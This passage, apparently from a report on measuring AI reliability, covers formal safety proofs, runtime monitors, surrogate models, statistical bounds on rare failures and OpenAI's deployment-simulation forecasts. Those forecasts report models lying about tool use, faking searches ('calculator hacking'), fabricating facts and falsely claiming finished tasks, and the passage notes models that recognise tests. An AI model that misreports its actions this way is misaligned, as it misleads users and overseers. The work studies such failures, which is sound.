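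The critics' favourite example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should operate only with a proof that the product is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Engineers have used formal methods on machines that operate in the physical world, but to prove narrower claims. The proofs for the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 covered errors in the computer's design, not the landing itself.

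Defenders of the approach have several replies. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on promising a failure rate of 0%. This answers the charge of claiming certainty, but it doesn't answer the objection about the world model. If the proof limits the probability of harm to ε whenever the world model is right, then

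P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the world model is wrong in a way that matters).

If ε is one in a million and the chance of a serious omission is 1%, the total is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the possible omission, which the proof doesn't address.

Omohundro replies that engineers can design new systems so that proofs about them are possible, as they do with chips. This works best when engineers control everything the proof depends on, which is true of a sandbox but not of a human body.

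Another reply is that the world model can be a sound abstraction, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. One proponent argued in an online discussion that if the resulting bounds are too loose, the proof fails and the AI system stays confined, which wastes effort but isn't dangerous. He also expects that existing model-checking methods won't scale to this task, and he regards a framework for assembling world models from components as the hard part of the project, which brings his view close to the critics'.

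Whether anyone can build a useful sound abstraction depends on what is being modelled. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the approach comes up as a way to use AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. An abstraction that allowed people to do anything in response to a message would be sound, but no message would pass. Another commenter calls it "risible" to claim that useful abstractions of this kind are feasible. He approves of monitoring a running system for anomalies but thinks this would be pointless if there were really a guarantee.

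The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, and a monitor can check whether it still is. For example, the file assistant's monitor could stop the session as soon as it found a link in the working folder. This weakens the critics' objection but doesn't remove it, because a monitor only helps with departures from the world model that it can detect in time.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to demonstrate that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The programme's Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose workflow. According to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), ARIA offered £18 million for a single team to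 lead the second phase of Technical Area 2.

ARIA stopped the selection close to the application deadline. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme's leaders had thought they would more likely than not choose no team. They also expected general progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities the team would have developed. ARIA now lists the whole technical area as cancelled. The programme has put more effort into mathematical tools and, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, will show their value in cybersecurity. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple, who led it before, has become an adviser.

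ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change is not a concession to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. But it does move the work to cybersecurity, where their objection is weaker because much of the world that the proof has to describe is software, which people wrote in a formal language and can inspect line by line.

### Markov chains fitted to an agent's runs

A team can also ignore the weights and model only what an agent does. It records many sessions, assigns each moment to one of a few coarse states, and counts how often each state follows another. The counts give a Markov chain small enough for a model checker, a program that can calculate the exact probability of reaching a given state.

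Suppose that a team records 1,000 sessions of the file assistant. The assistant is either working or about to run a clean-up command, and a session ends when the assistant finishes or deletes a file outside the folder. From the working state, the recordings contain 2,000 moves to a clean-up and 996 to the finish. Of the 2,000 clean-ups, 1,996 lead back to work and 4 lead to an outside deletion. If p is the probability that a session which starts with work ends in a deletion, then

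p = (2000/2996) × (0.002 + 0.998p),

which gives p = 0.004. The team knew this already, because 4 of the 1,000 sessions ended that way. The chain becomes useful for questions that the recordings don't answer directly, such as what would happen if a user asked for ten clean-ups in one session. Its answer is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or 2.0%.

Four deletions are not many, so the team should allow for chance. At 95% confidence, 4 deletions in 2,000 clean-ups are compatible with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.51% per clean-up. An interval Markov chain with these limits gives a probability between 0.5% and 5.0% of at least one deletion in ten clean-ups.

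This range is reliable only if the coarse states contain everything that affects the chance of failure. Suppose that the first clean-up always deletes an outside file on computers with a certain rare setting, and that no clean-up ever does so on other computers. About 668 of the 1,000 sessions included a clean-up, so about 0.6% of those users had the setting. A session with ten clean-ups then has a 0.6% chance of failure, the same as a session with one. More data would make the team more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 times as many sessions in the same proportions, the range for ten clean-ups would narrow to between 1.8% and 2.2%, which excludes the true 0.6%.

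In the recordings, all four deletions happened at the first clean-up of a session. About a third of the clean-ups are first ones, so if every clean-up were equally risky, the chance of this would be only about 1%. A team can therefore discover that its chain lacks a state by checking whether the past affects the next step once the present state is known. But the team has to know which part of the past to check, and rare failures provide few cases to examine.

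*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses fitted chains to predict agents' failures. While an agent runs, the program finds the agent's current state in a chain learned from earlier runs and calculates the probability that the agent will later reach an unsafe state. It intervenes if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In tests with simulated household robots, it intervened early in up to 93.6% of unsafe tasks with a low threshold. In a mode that prompted agents to reconsider, they still completed up to 80.4% of their tasks. In test scenarios for self-driving vehicles, the program predicted every traffic violation and collision, up to 38.66 seconds ahead.

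In the best household result, 6.4% of unsafe tasks still get no early intervention. That would be too many for a universal claim, but the method may be worthwhile as an extra safeguard. The computation needed to check the chain depends on its number of coarse states and not on the size of the language model, so a team can use this method with the largest models. The model checker's answer is exact for the fitted chain, but it gives no guarantee about the language model because the chain is only a surrogate for the agent.

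### Surrogates that predict a language model's actions

A surrogate can keep much more detail than a handful of coarse states. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests how much this extra detail helps with a group of 17 interacting agents, each of which has a position on a circle. At every step, each agent reads a description of where the others are relative to itself and chooses to advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to a language model, which a good surrogate would make unnecessary.

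The researchers described the same positions in three formats: a summary of six numbers and two tables that divided the circle into 24 parts and listed the share of agents in each. One table labelled the parts by their centres and the other by their end points. Agents that used GPT-5.4-mini gathered in all six runs with the summary, at both step sizes tested, and in no run with either table. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger step size, the result was the reverse.

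The format also mattered when the positions were fixed. Ezaki and colleagues showed GPT-5.4-mini 48 identical situations in each format and compared the probabilities of the three actions, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The average distance between formats was 0.344, compared with 0.092 when they repeated the same measurement. Even the two tables, which contain the same shares, differed by 0.290. An abstraction that records only the agents' positions therefore leaves out how the harness writes those positions down, which also affects the agents' behaviour.

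The researchers then fitted a separate surrogate for each format and evaluated the surrogates at four levels. Only a surrogate that passed one level went on to the next.

1. *Repeatability.* Can a surrogate fitted to one batch of the language model's responses predict a second batch for the same situations? The researchers used this level to choose the type of surrogate. The first surrogate for the summary format had a typical error of 0.12 in the probability that an agent would move.
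2. *New artificial situations.* Can the surrogate predict responses to situations that the researchers designed but left out of the training data? All three surrogates met the criteria set in advance.
3. *Situations that the agents create.* Do these resemble the training data, and did the language model respond consistently to similar cases? For the table labelled by centres, none of the 36 situations checked had adequate support in the training data. For the table labelled by end points, 5.3% of 1,430 did. The researchers stopped work on both surrogates here.
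4. *New group runs.* Can the surrogate predict complete runs that it had no part in producing? Only the surrogate for the summary format got this far, and its results on 44 new runs were mixed.

The third level catches a problem that ordinary accuracy tests miss. When a surrogate controls an agent, each predicted action changes what every agent sees next. A small error can lead the group into situations the training data don't cover, where the next error may be larger. The file assistant would have the same problem, because every command it runs can change the disk it reads later.

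Similarity to the training data did not guarantee a reliable prediction either. With the table labelled by end points, every situation that the agents created had an exact match in the training data. But in 64.4% of cases, the language model's responses to the nearest training examples differed too much to support a prediction. Ezaki and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the surrogate lacked a relevant feature, the samples were too small, or the provider had changed the model in the meantime. Measuring only the distance to the nearest example would not have revealed the problem. The softball example in the discussion of model discrepancy poses the same problem.

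The surrogate for the summary format initially gave agents a probability of roughly 4% to 24% of staying still in situations where the language model always moved. The error arose because the surrogate did not distinguish these situations from ones where the other agents were evenly balanced on both sides and staying was correct. After the researchers separated the two kinds of situation, the average predicted probability of staying in cases where the language model always moved fell from 13% to 3%.

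They then froze the revised surrogate and compared it with the original on the 44 new runs, which used different step sizes and either 9 or 17 agents. On average, its error was 0.057 smaller for the share of agents that moved and 0.013 smaller for how closely the agents gathered at the end, both on scales from 0 to 1. Some individual predictions became worse. The repair helped overall, but these results do not show that the surrogate could replace the language model in a safety test. The agents also had only three possible actions and no memory, so a coding agent would be much harder to approximate with a surrogate.

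### Using a surrogate to choose the tests

In active testing, a surrogate helps testers choose which questions to check, without replacing the language model being tested. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method where testers have plenty of questions but must pay for each correct answer. The surrogate, another language model, estimates how badly the tested model is likely to do on each question. Testers pick the questions with high estimates more often, then weight the results to correct the resulting bias.

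Write Lᵢ for the tested model's loss on question i, a number that is larger for worse answers, and N for the number of questions. If testers pick question i with probability qᵢ, they record Lᵢ / (N·qᵢ). The expected value of this record is

Σ qᵢ · Lᵢ / (N·qᵢ) = (1/N) Σ Lᵢ,

which is the true average loss. This is correct for any surrogate, however bad, as long as every question has some chance of selection. The surrogate affects only how much the estimate varies. Berrada and colleagues use a version of the weights that allows for repeated picks without choosing the same question twice.

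Suppose four questions have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, so the average is 0.5. With a perfect surrogate, testers pick each question in proportion to its loss, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85, and the weighted result is exactly 0.5 whichever question they pick. If the surrogate wrongly predicts the highest loss for the first question, testers pick that question with probability 0.85 and the last with probability 0.05. They then get about 0.03 most of the time and 8.5 when they pick the last question. The long-run average is still 0.5, but a single result is a very unreliable estimate of it.

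Berrada and colleagues tested versions of the models Llama-2 and Gemma-3 on five sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They built their surrogates with little computation by giving a model up to 50 worked examples in its prompt. On the four easier sets, active testing, which uses a surrogate to choose the test questions, reduced the error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion weights could also guide the testing of a model with 70 billion.

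Weak surrogates gave no such benefit on MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The smallest Gemma-3 model, with 1 billion weights, answered 25% of them correctly, the same as guessing among four choices. With this model as the surrogate, active testing did no better than random selection. The 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model answered 42% correctly. Berrada and colleagues describe its results as comparable to random selection too, but in their detailed figures, the squared error in testing the larger Llama-2 model was about 30% higher than with random selection after 400 answers.

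A stronger surrogate is not always better. When testers used the large Llama-2 model as the surrogate for itself on film reviews, the squared error after 400 answers was more than three times that of random selection. Mistakes in the answer key caused this. The surrogate and the tested model both rated certain reviews as easy, so testers rarely picked them. Some of these reviews had the wrong label in the key, so their recorded loss was very high, and they received a large weight when testers did pick them. The problem disappeared when the researchers removed the reviews with the highest losses, most of which had wrong labels.

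Testers usually have only one set of results and can't compare it with the truth, so they need a warning when active testing goes wrong. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their intervals should contain the true error 95% of the time. They did so 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most cases where testers had at least 100 answers.

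The researchers also tried using the surrogate to supply the answers as well as choose the questions. This usually did much worse. With a fixed surrogate, the estimate stays the same however many real answers the testers collect, so they can't correct it by testing more.

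## What random sampling can show

A tester can also work without a surrogate by drawing inputs at random from the reference distribution, running the system on each one and counting the failures. The tester can then calculate from the count how high the true failure rate might still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the system's failure rate is p and that a tester runs n independent trials. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean result becomes implausible, set this probability to 5%:

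(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without seeing a disastrous complication. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% on the complication rate, and the exact calculation gives 9.5%.

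Suppose a developer checks one reply from each of a million randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing wrong. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, which would mean up to 7,500 failures a day on a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day. To show that the service fails at most once a day, the developer would need to check 7.5 billion replies, equal to three days of traffic, and find no failures. If a sample of n replies contains one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

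The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the tester believed beforehand (the prior), and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. After a million trials without a failure, a tester who started by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely should expect a rate of 1 in a million, with a 95% upper bound of 3 in a million. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives an expected rate of 0.5 in a million and a bound of 1.9 in a million.

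Adding bounds together can also make the result too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the developer looked for 20 kinds of failure in the million replies and found none. Adding the 20 separate bounds gives 60 in a million. But because the sample contained none of the 20 kinds, the rule also applies to all of them together, which gives 3 in a million.

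### Failure rates too low to establish by testing

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of verifying very low failure rates decades before language models existed. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours as an example of how safety-critical industries state their requirements. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below this target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years.

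Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They also asked whether testers could save time by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program they examined, removing six bugs had reduced the probability of failure on each input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

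Debugging slows down because testing finds frequent bugs first and leaves the rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found this pattern in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

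Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a period without failures implies. If a tester starts from a certain form of complete ignorance and a program runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To be equally confident about the next billion hours, the tester needs a billion hours of testing without failure. Someone with other evidence of reliability can claim more, but most of the support for the claim then comes from that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that a tester who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and will test for only 1,000, must essentially believe before testing that the program will run for a million hours without failure.

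Driverless cars have a less extreme safety target. Human drivers in the US cause about one death for every 100 million miles. Showing by test drives that a driverless car is at least as safe would take 275 million miles, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. The calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test, so a car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing, and a car twice as safe would have a 22% chance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

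Time is less of an obstacle for a chatbot, because its developer can run huge numbers of conversations in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after 20 years and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The limit then becomes whether people can trust the test set-up and the procedure for judging whether each result is correct. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

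### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that every trial is a separate draw from the reference distribution. Suppose a developer checks a million replies, 20 from each of 50,000 conversations. If the replies in a conversation either all fail or all pass, those 20 replies count as one trial. The sample then contains only 50,000 trials, and the bound rises from 3 in a million to 60 in a million.

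Replies in the same conversation are usually less alike than that. If ρ is the correlation between their outcomes and m is the number of replies from each conversation, a common approximation for the number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 20 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between replies in the same conversation, a million replies give as much information as about 345,000 independent ones, and the bound is 8.7 in a million.

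Repeating the same prompts can be even more misleading. Suppose that 0.2% of prompts in the reference distribution always cause a failure and the rest never do. If a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random and runs each 1,000 times, the chance of drawing none of the failing prompts is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. The tester would then see a million runs without a failure, although the true failure rate is 2,000 in a million. Repeated runs do measure how consistently a model handles a given task, which Rabanser and colleagues score separately from its success rate.

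A test set-up can leave the same condition out of every trial, and running more trials doesn't fix this. If every session of the file assistant starts from a copy of the same disk, and that disk contains no file named "~", a million sessions without a failure provide no evidence about disks that do contain one.

Tests also lose their independence when testers find a failure, repair the model and run the same tests again. The testers chose the repair to pass those tests, so passing them no longer shows how the model would do on a random sample. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a long failure-free run afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. A retrained language model therefore needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

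### Errors by the grader

Sampling requires a way to decide whether each trial was a failure. A program can check exactly whether files have disappeared, but it can't easily determine whether a reply encourages unhealthy emotional dependence. Developers often use another language model to make that kind of judgement.

Let s be the probability that the grader flags a real failure, and f the probability that it flags an acceptable reply. The share of replies it flags is

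p · s + (1 − p) · f.

The rule of three gives a weaker bound when the grader misses failures. Suppose the model fails at rate p and the grader catches a share s of the failures. If the grader flags nothing in n trials, the rule limits p · s to 3/n, so the bound on p is 3/(s · n). A grader that catches only half of the failures doubles the bound. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, no sample size can bound how often that kind occurs.

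False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is a real failure and the grader catches it, but the grader also flags one acceptable reply in 10,000. Out of every 100,000 replies, it flags about 11, of which 10 are false alarms. People can identify the false alarms by reading the flagged replies. Moshood and colleagues' reviewers did this and confirmed only 19 of 312.

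Finding the missed failures is much harder, because reviewers have to look among the replies that the grader passed. If they read 3,000 of these at random and find nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 could still be a missed failure, which is 100 times the failure rate in the example. Developers can instead test the grader on known failures. If it catches all 60 in a test set, s is at least 95% with 95% confidence. But somebody had already recognised those 60, so the grader may do worse on new kinds of failure.

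Like the models in an ensemble, a grader and the model it tests may miss the same problems. Littlewood and Strigini describe one cause of such shared failures in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

### A simulated deployment compared with the real one

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used random sampling to forecast how OpenAI's models would behave after release. They cut off old conversations after a randomly chosen user message, had the new model write the next reply, and used a grader to label the replies. After the release, they applied the same grader, with the same instructions, to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of each label to validate the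 simulation as a model of the deployment. OpenAI later used the same method for its GPT-5.6 Sol forecasts.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample again included only users who shared their data with OpenAI, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files and programs that call the models directly. The measured rates therefore apply to only part of the models' use.

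A GPT-5 model graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which are still a fair test because the team could not adjust them to fit the outcomes. The forecasts for the other models were retrospective.

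### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of how often misbehaviour occurs had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with this error would be about 15 or 6.7. OpenAI adds that errors in the tail can be "roughly 10x larger". The rates below, all per 100,000 replies, come from Williams and colleagues.

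| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Forecasts of rare behaviours also rest on few examples. If the simulation used about 200,000 conversations, a forecast of 1.3 in 100,000 is based on only two or three flagged replies.

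The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which a median error of 1.5 doesn't show. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on a forecast that is too low may release a model that misbehaves more often than expected.

Williams and colleagues' forecasts did not beat a simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, although the researchers had predicted that they would. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The researchers attribute this to small changes between the two models and to a fixed bias in the simulation.

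The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on rates that changed, and nobody knows before a release which rates those will be.

The simulation's forecasts of whether a behaviour would become more or less common are better evidence. They were right for 84% of changes of at least that size. In the 13 cases where both methods applied, the simulation was right 12 times, and OpenAI's usual tests on prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour were right 7 times. The simulation also predicted almost exactly the tripling in lies about tools, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed.

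The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's actual rates better than the usual tests did for 6 of 9 behaviours. The overall difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not present the result as confirmation.

All these comparisons use the same grader for the forecast and the outcome. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie in both, the two rates may match closely even though both are too low. The results show that the simulation can predict the grader's findings after release, which is useful only to the extent that the grader is accurate.

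### Searching for unknown misbehaviour

Counting known behaviours can't reveal a new one, so the researchers also had a program search the replies for behaviours outside their list. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before the release. The researchers treat this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they ran the search in retrospect.

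For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies, after a search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.4 in 100,000, but only if the search could recognise a new behaviour from a single example. The researchers instead assumed that the search would reliably find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. These more cautious assumptions raised the bound nearly sevenfold, but it still depends on the search's sensitivity, for which the only evidence is one success.

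### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment. If the model misbehaves at a different rate in these replies than in the real ones, the difference is due to the simulated environment or to chance. The researchers then compared these new replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, which isolates the effect of the change in prompts.

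The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulated replies were generated by different software from that behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. The smaller median error of 1.2 in OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.5 is consistent with that fix.

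Changes in prompts may be harder to deal with. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week with a single model than between successive models. Some of this variation may reflect updates to the models' standing instructions. Using the most recent conversations may reduce the error, but past conversations can't show how people will use a new capability. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

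The simulation replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The simulated conversations seem realistic to a language model. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of traditional evaluations. This realism makes a model less likely to behave well in the simulation only because it has recognised a test.

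### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder, because the results of its tool calls can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Reconstructing all of them is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to produce the results of the tool calls. They replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees, originally with GPT-5.4, and replaced the agent's model with GPT-5.5. The tool simulator, which also used GPT-5.4, had four aids:

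- the original session, so that it could return the same result for an identical command;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside access;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 itself, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real sessions, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars".

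The comparison of misbehaviour rates is more relevant to safety, because a tool result can look realistic and still be wrong. Suppose the file assistant redefines HOME and then runs a clean-up command. If the tool simulator runs both commands in a copy of the system, it will record the deletion. If it only writes a plausible reply, it may report a successful clean-up and hide the failure. The original session also helps least when the new model does something the old one did not, which is how a new kind of failure would begin.

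### Using public conversations

Only OpenAI can sample from its private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats released. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of the conversations.

Predictions based on WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the grader had used to detect deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference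 that could be due to chance.

This is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a developer's claims about common misbehaviour in chat. The researchers did not test whether public data would work as well for coding agents. The older conversations came from ChatGPT, so they may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models.

### Failures that the sample misses

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at this limit would occur 12,500 times a day. A random sample of 200,000 messages would still have a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

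Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The probability that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 9.5%.

The developer has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million conversations, and the grader would also have to recognise the failure.

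OpenAI calls its simulation "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial tests, in which people or programs try to make the model fail. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias. They caution that even this could miss a failure that depends on a new capability, if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

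## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias. This is a form of importance sampling, which physicists developed in the 1940s to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield. Nearly every simulated particle stops inside the shield, so plain sampling wastes almost all of the computation.

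### Drawing more failures and correcting for it

As before, D(x) is the probability of input x under the reference distribution and q(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. The tester chooses another distribution G that produces failures more often. Since

p = Σ D(x) · q(x) = Σ G(x) · [D(x)/G(x)] · q(x),

the tester can draw inputs from G, record D(x)/G(x) for each failure and 0 for each pass, and average the results. As in active testing, the average is correct in the long run if every input that can fail has some chance of selection.

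Take some invented numbers for the file assistant. One session in 10,000 starts in a project that contains a file named "~". The assistant deletes the home folder in a tenth of those sessions and never does so in others, so its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A plain sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of containing a failure. If the tester puts such a file into half of the 1,000 sessions, about 50 fail. These sessions are 5,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure has a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is

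50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001.

Its standard error is 14% of its value. Plain sampling would need about 5.3 million sessions to do as well.

This works because the tester knew where to look. Suppose the assistant also fails in one ordinary session in 100,000 for a reason nobody has thought of, and this doubles the true rate. The 500 ordinary sessions in the test have only a 0.5% chance of including such a failure, so the tester almost always reports half the true rate, with the same reassuring 14%. If the test does include one, the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true rate. The estimate is "unbiased", meaning that it is correct on average over many tests, but the tester runs only one.

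If each input either always fails or never fails, the ideal G draws only failures, in proportion to their probability under D. Constructing this G would require knowing all the failures in advance, so practical methods search for an approximation.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a benchmark for such methods. Wu and Hilton fed three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, random strings from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal digits. The task was to estimate how often a transformer would rank a particular token as the most likely next token. They obtained reference answers from about 4.3 billion random strings per distribution and picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities with only 65,536 runs. Even the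 reference answers are rough for the rarest targets, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers use the network's gradients to estimate how much changing each input token would raise the target's score. One sampler adjusts the probabilities at each position separately. The other moves from string to string by changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together. The first did better on the smaller networks and the second on the larger ones, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the task is much simpler than testing a deployed model. The input tokens are independent, and the "failure" is a single token that a developer could easily filter out.

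### Learning where failures cluster

Gradients require access to the weights. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, instead learned G from the failures they observed. They tested three fairly small models on school-level maths problems, made from templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template gives about 100,000 problems. The model attempts each problem several times and fails if its most common answer is wrong.

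The failures were highly concentrated. In a template about a juggler, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b came from problems in which 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, exploits such patterns:

1. Draw problems from the current G, which at first treats every value as equally likely.
2. Keep the problems that the model gets wrong.
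3. For each blank, raise the probability of the values that appear in those problems, and return to step 1.

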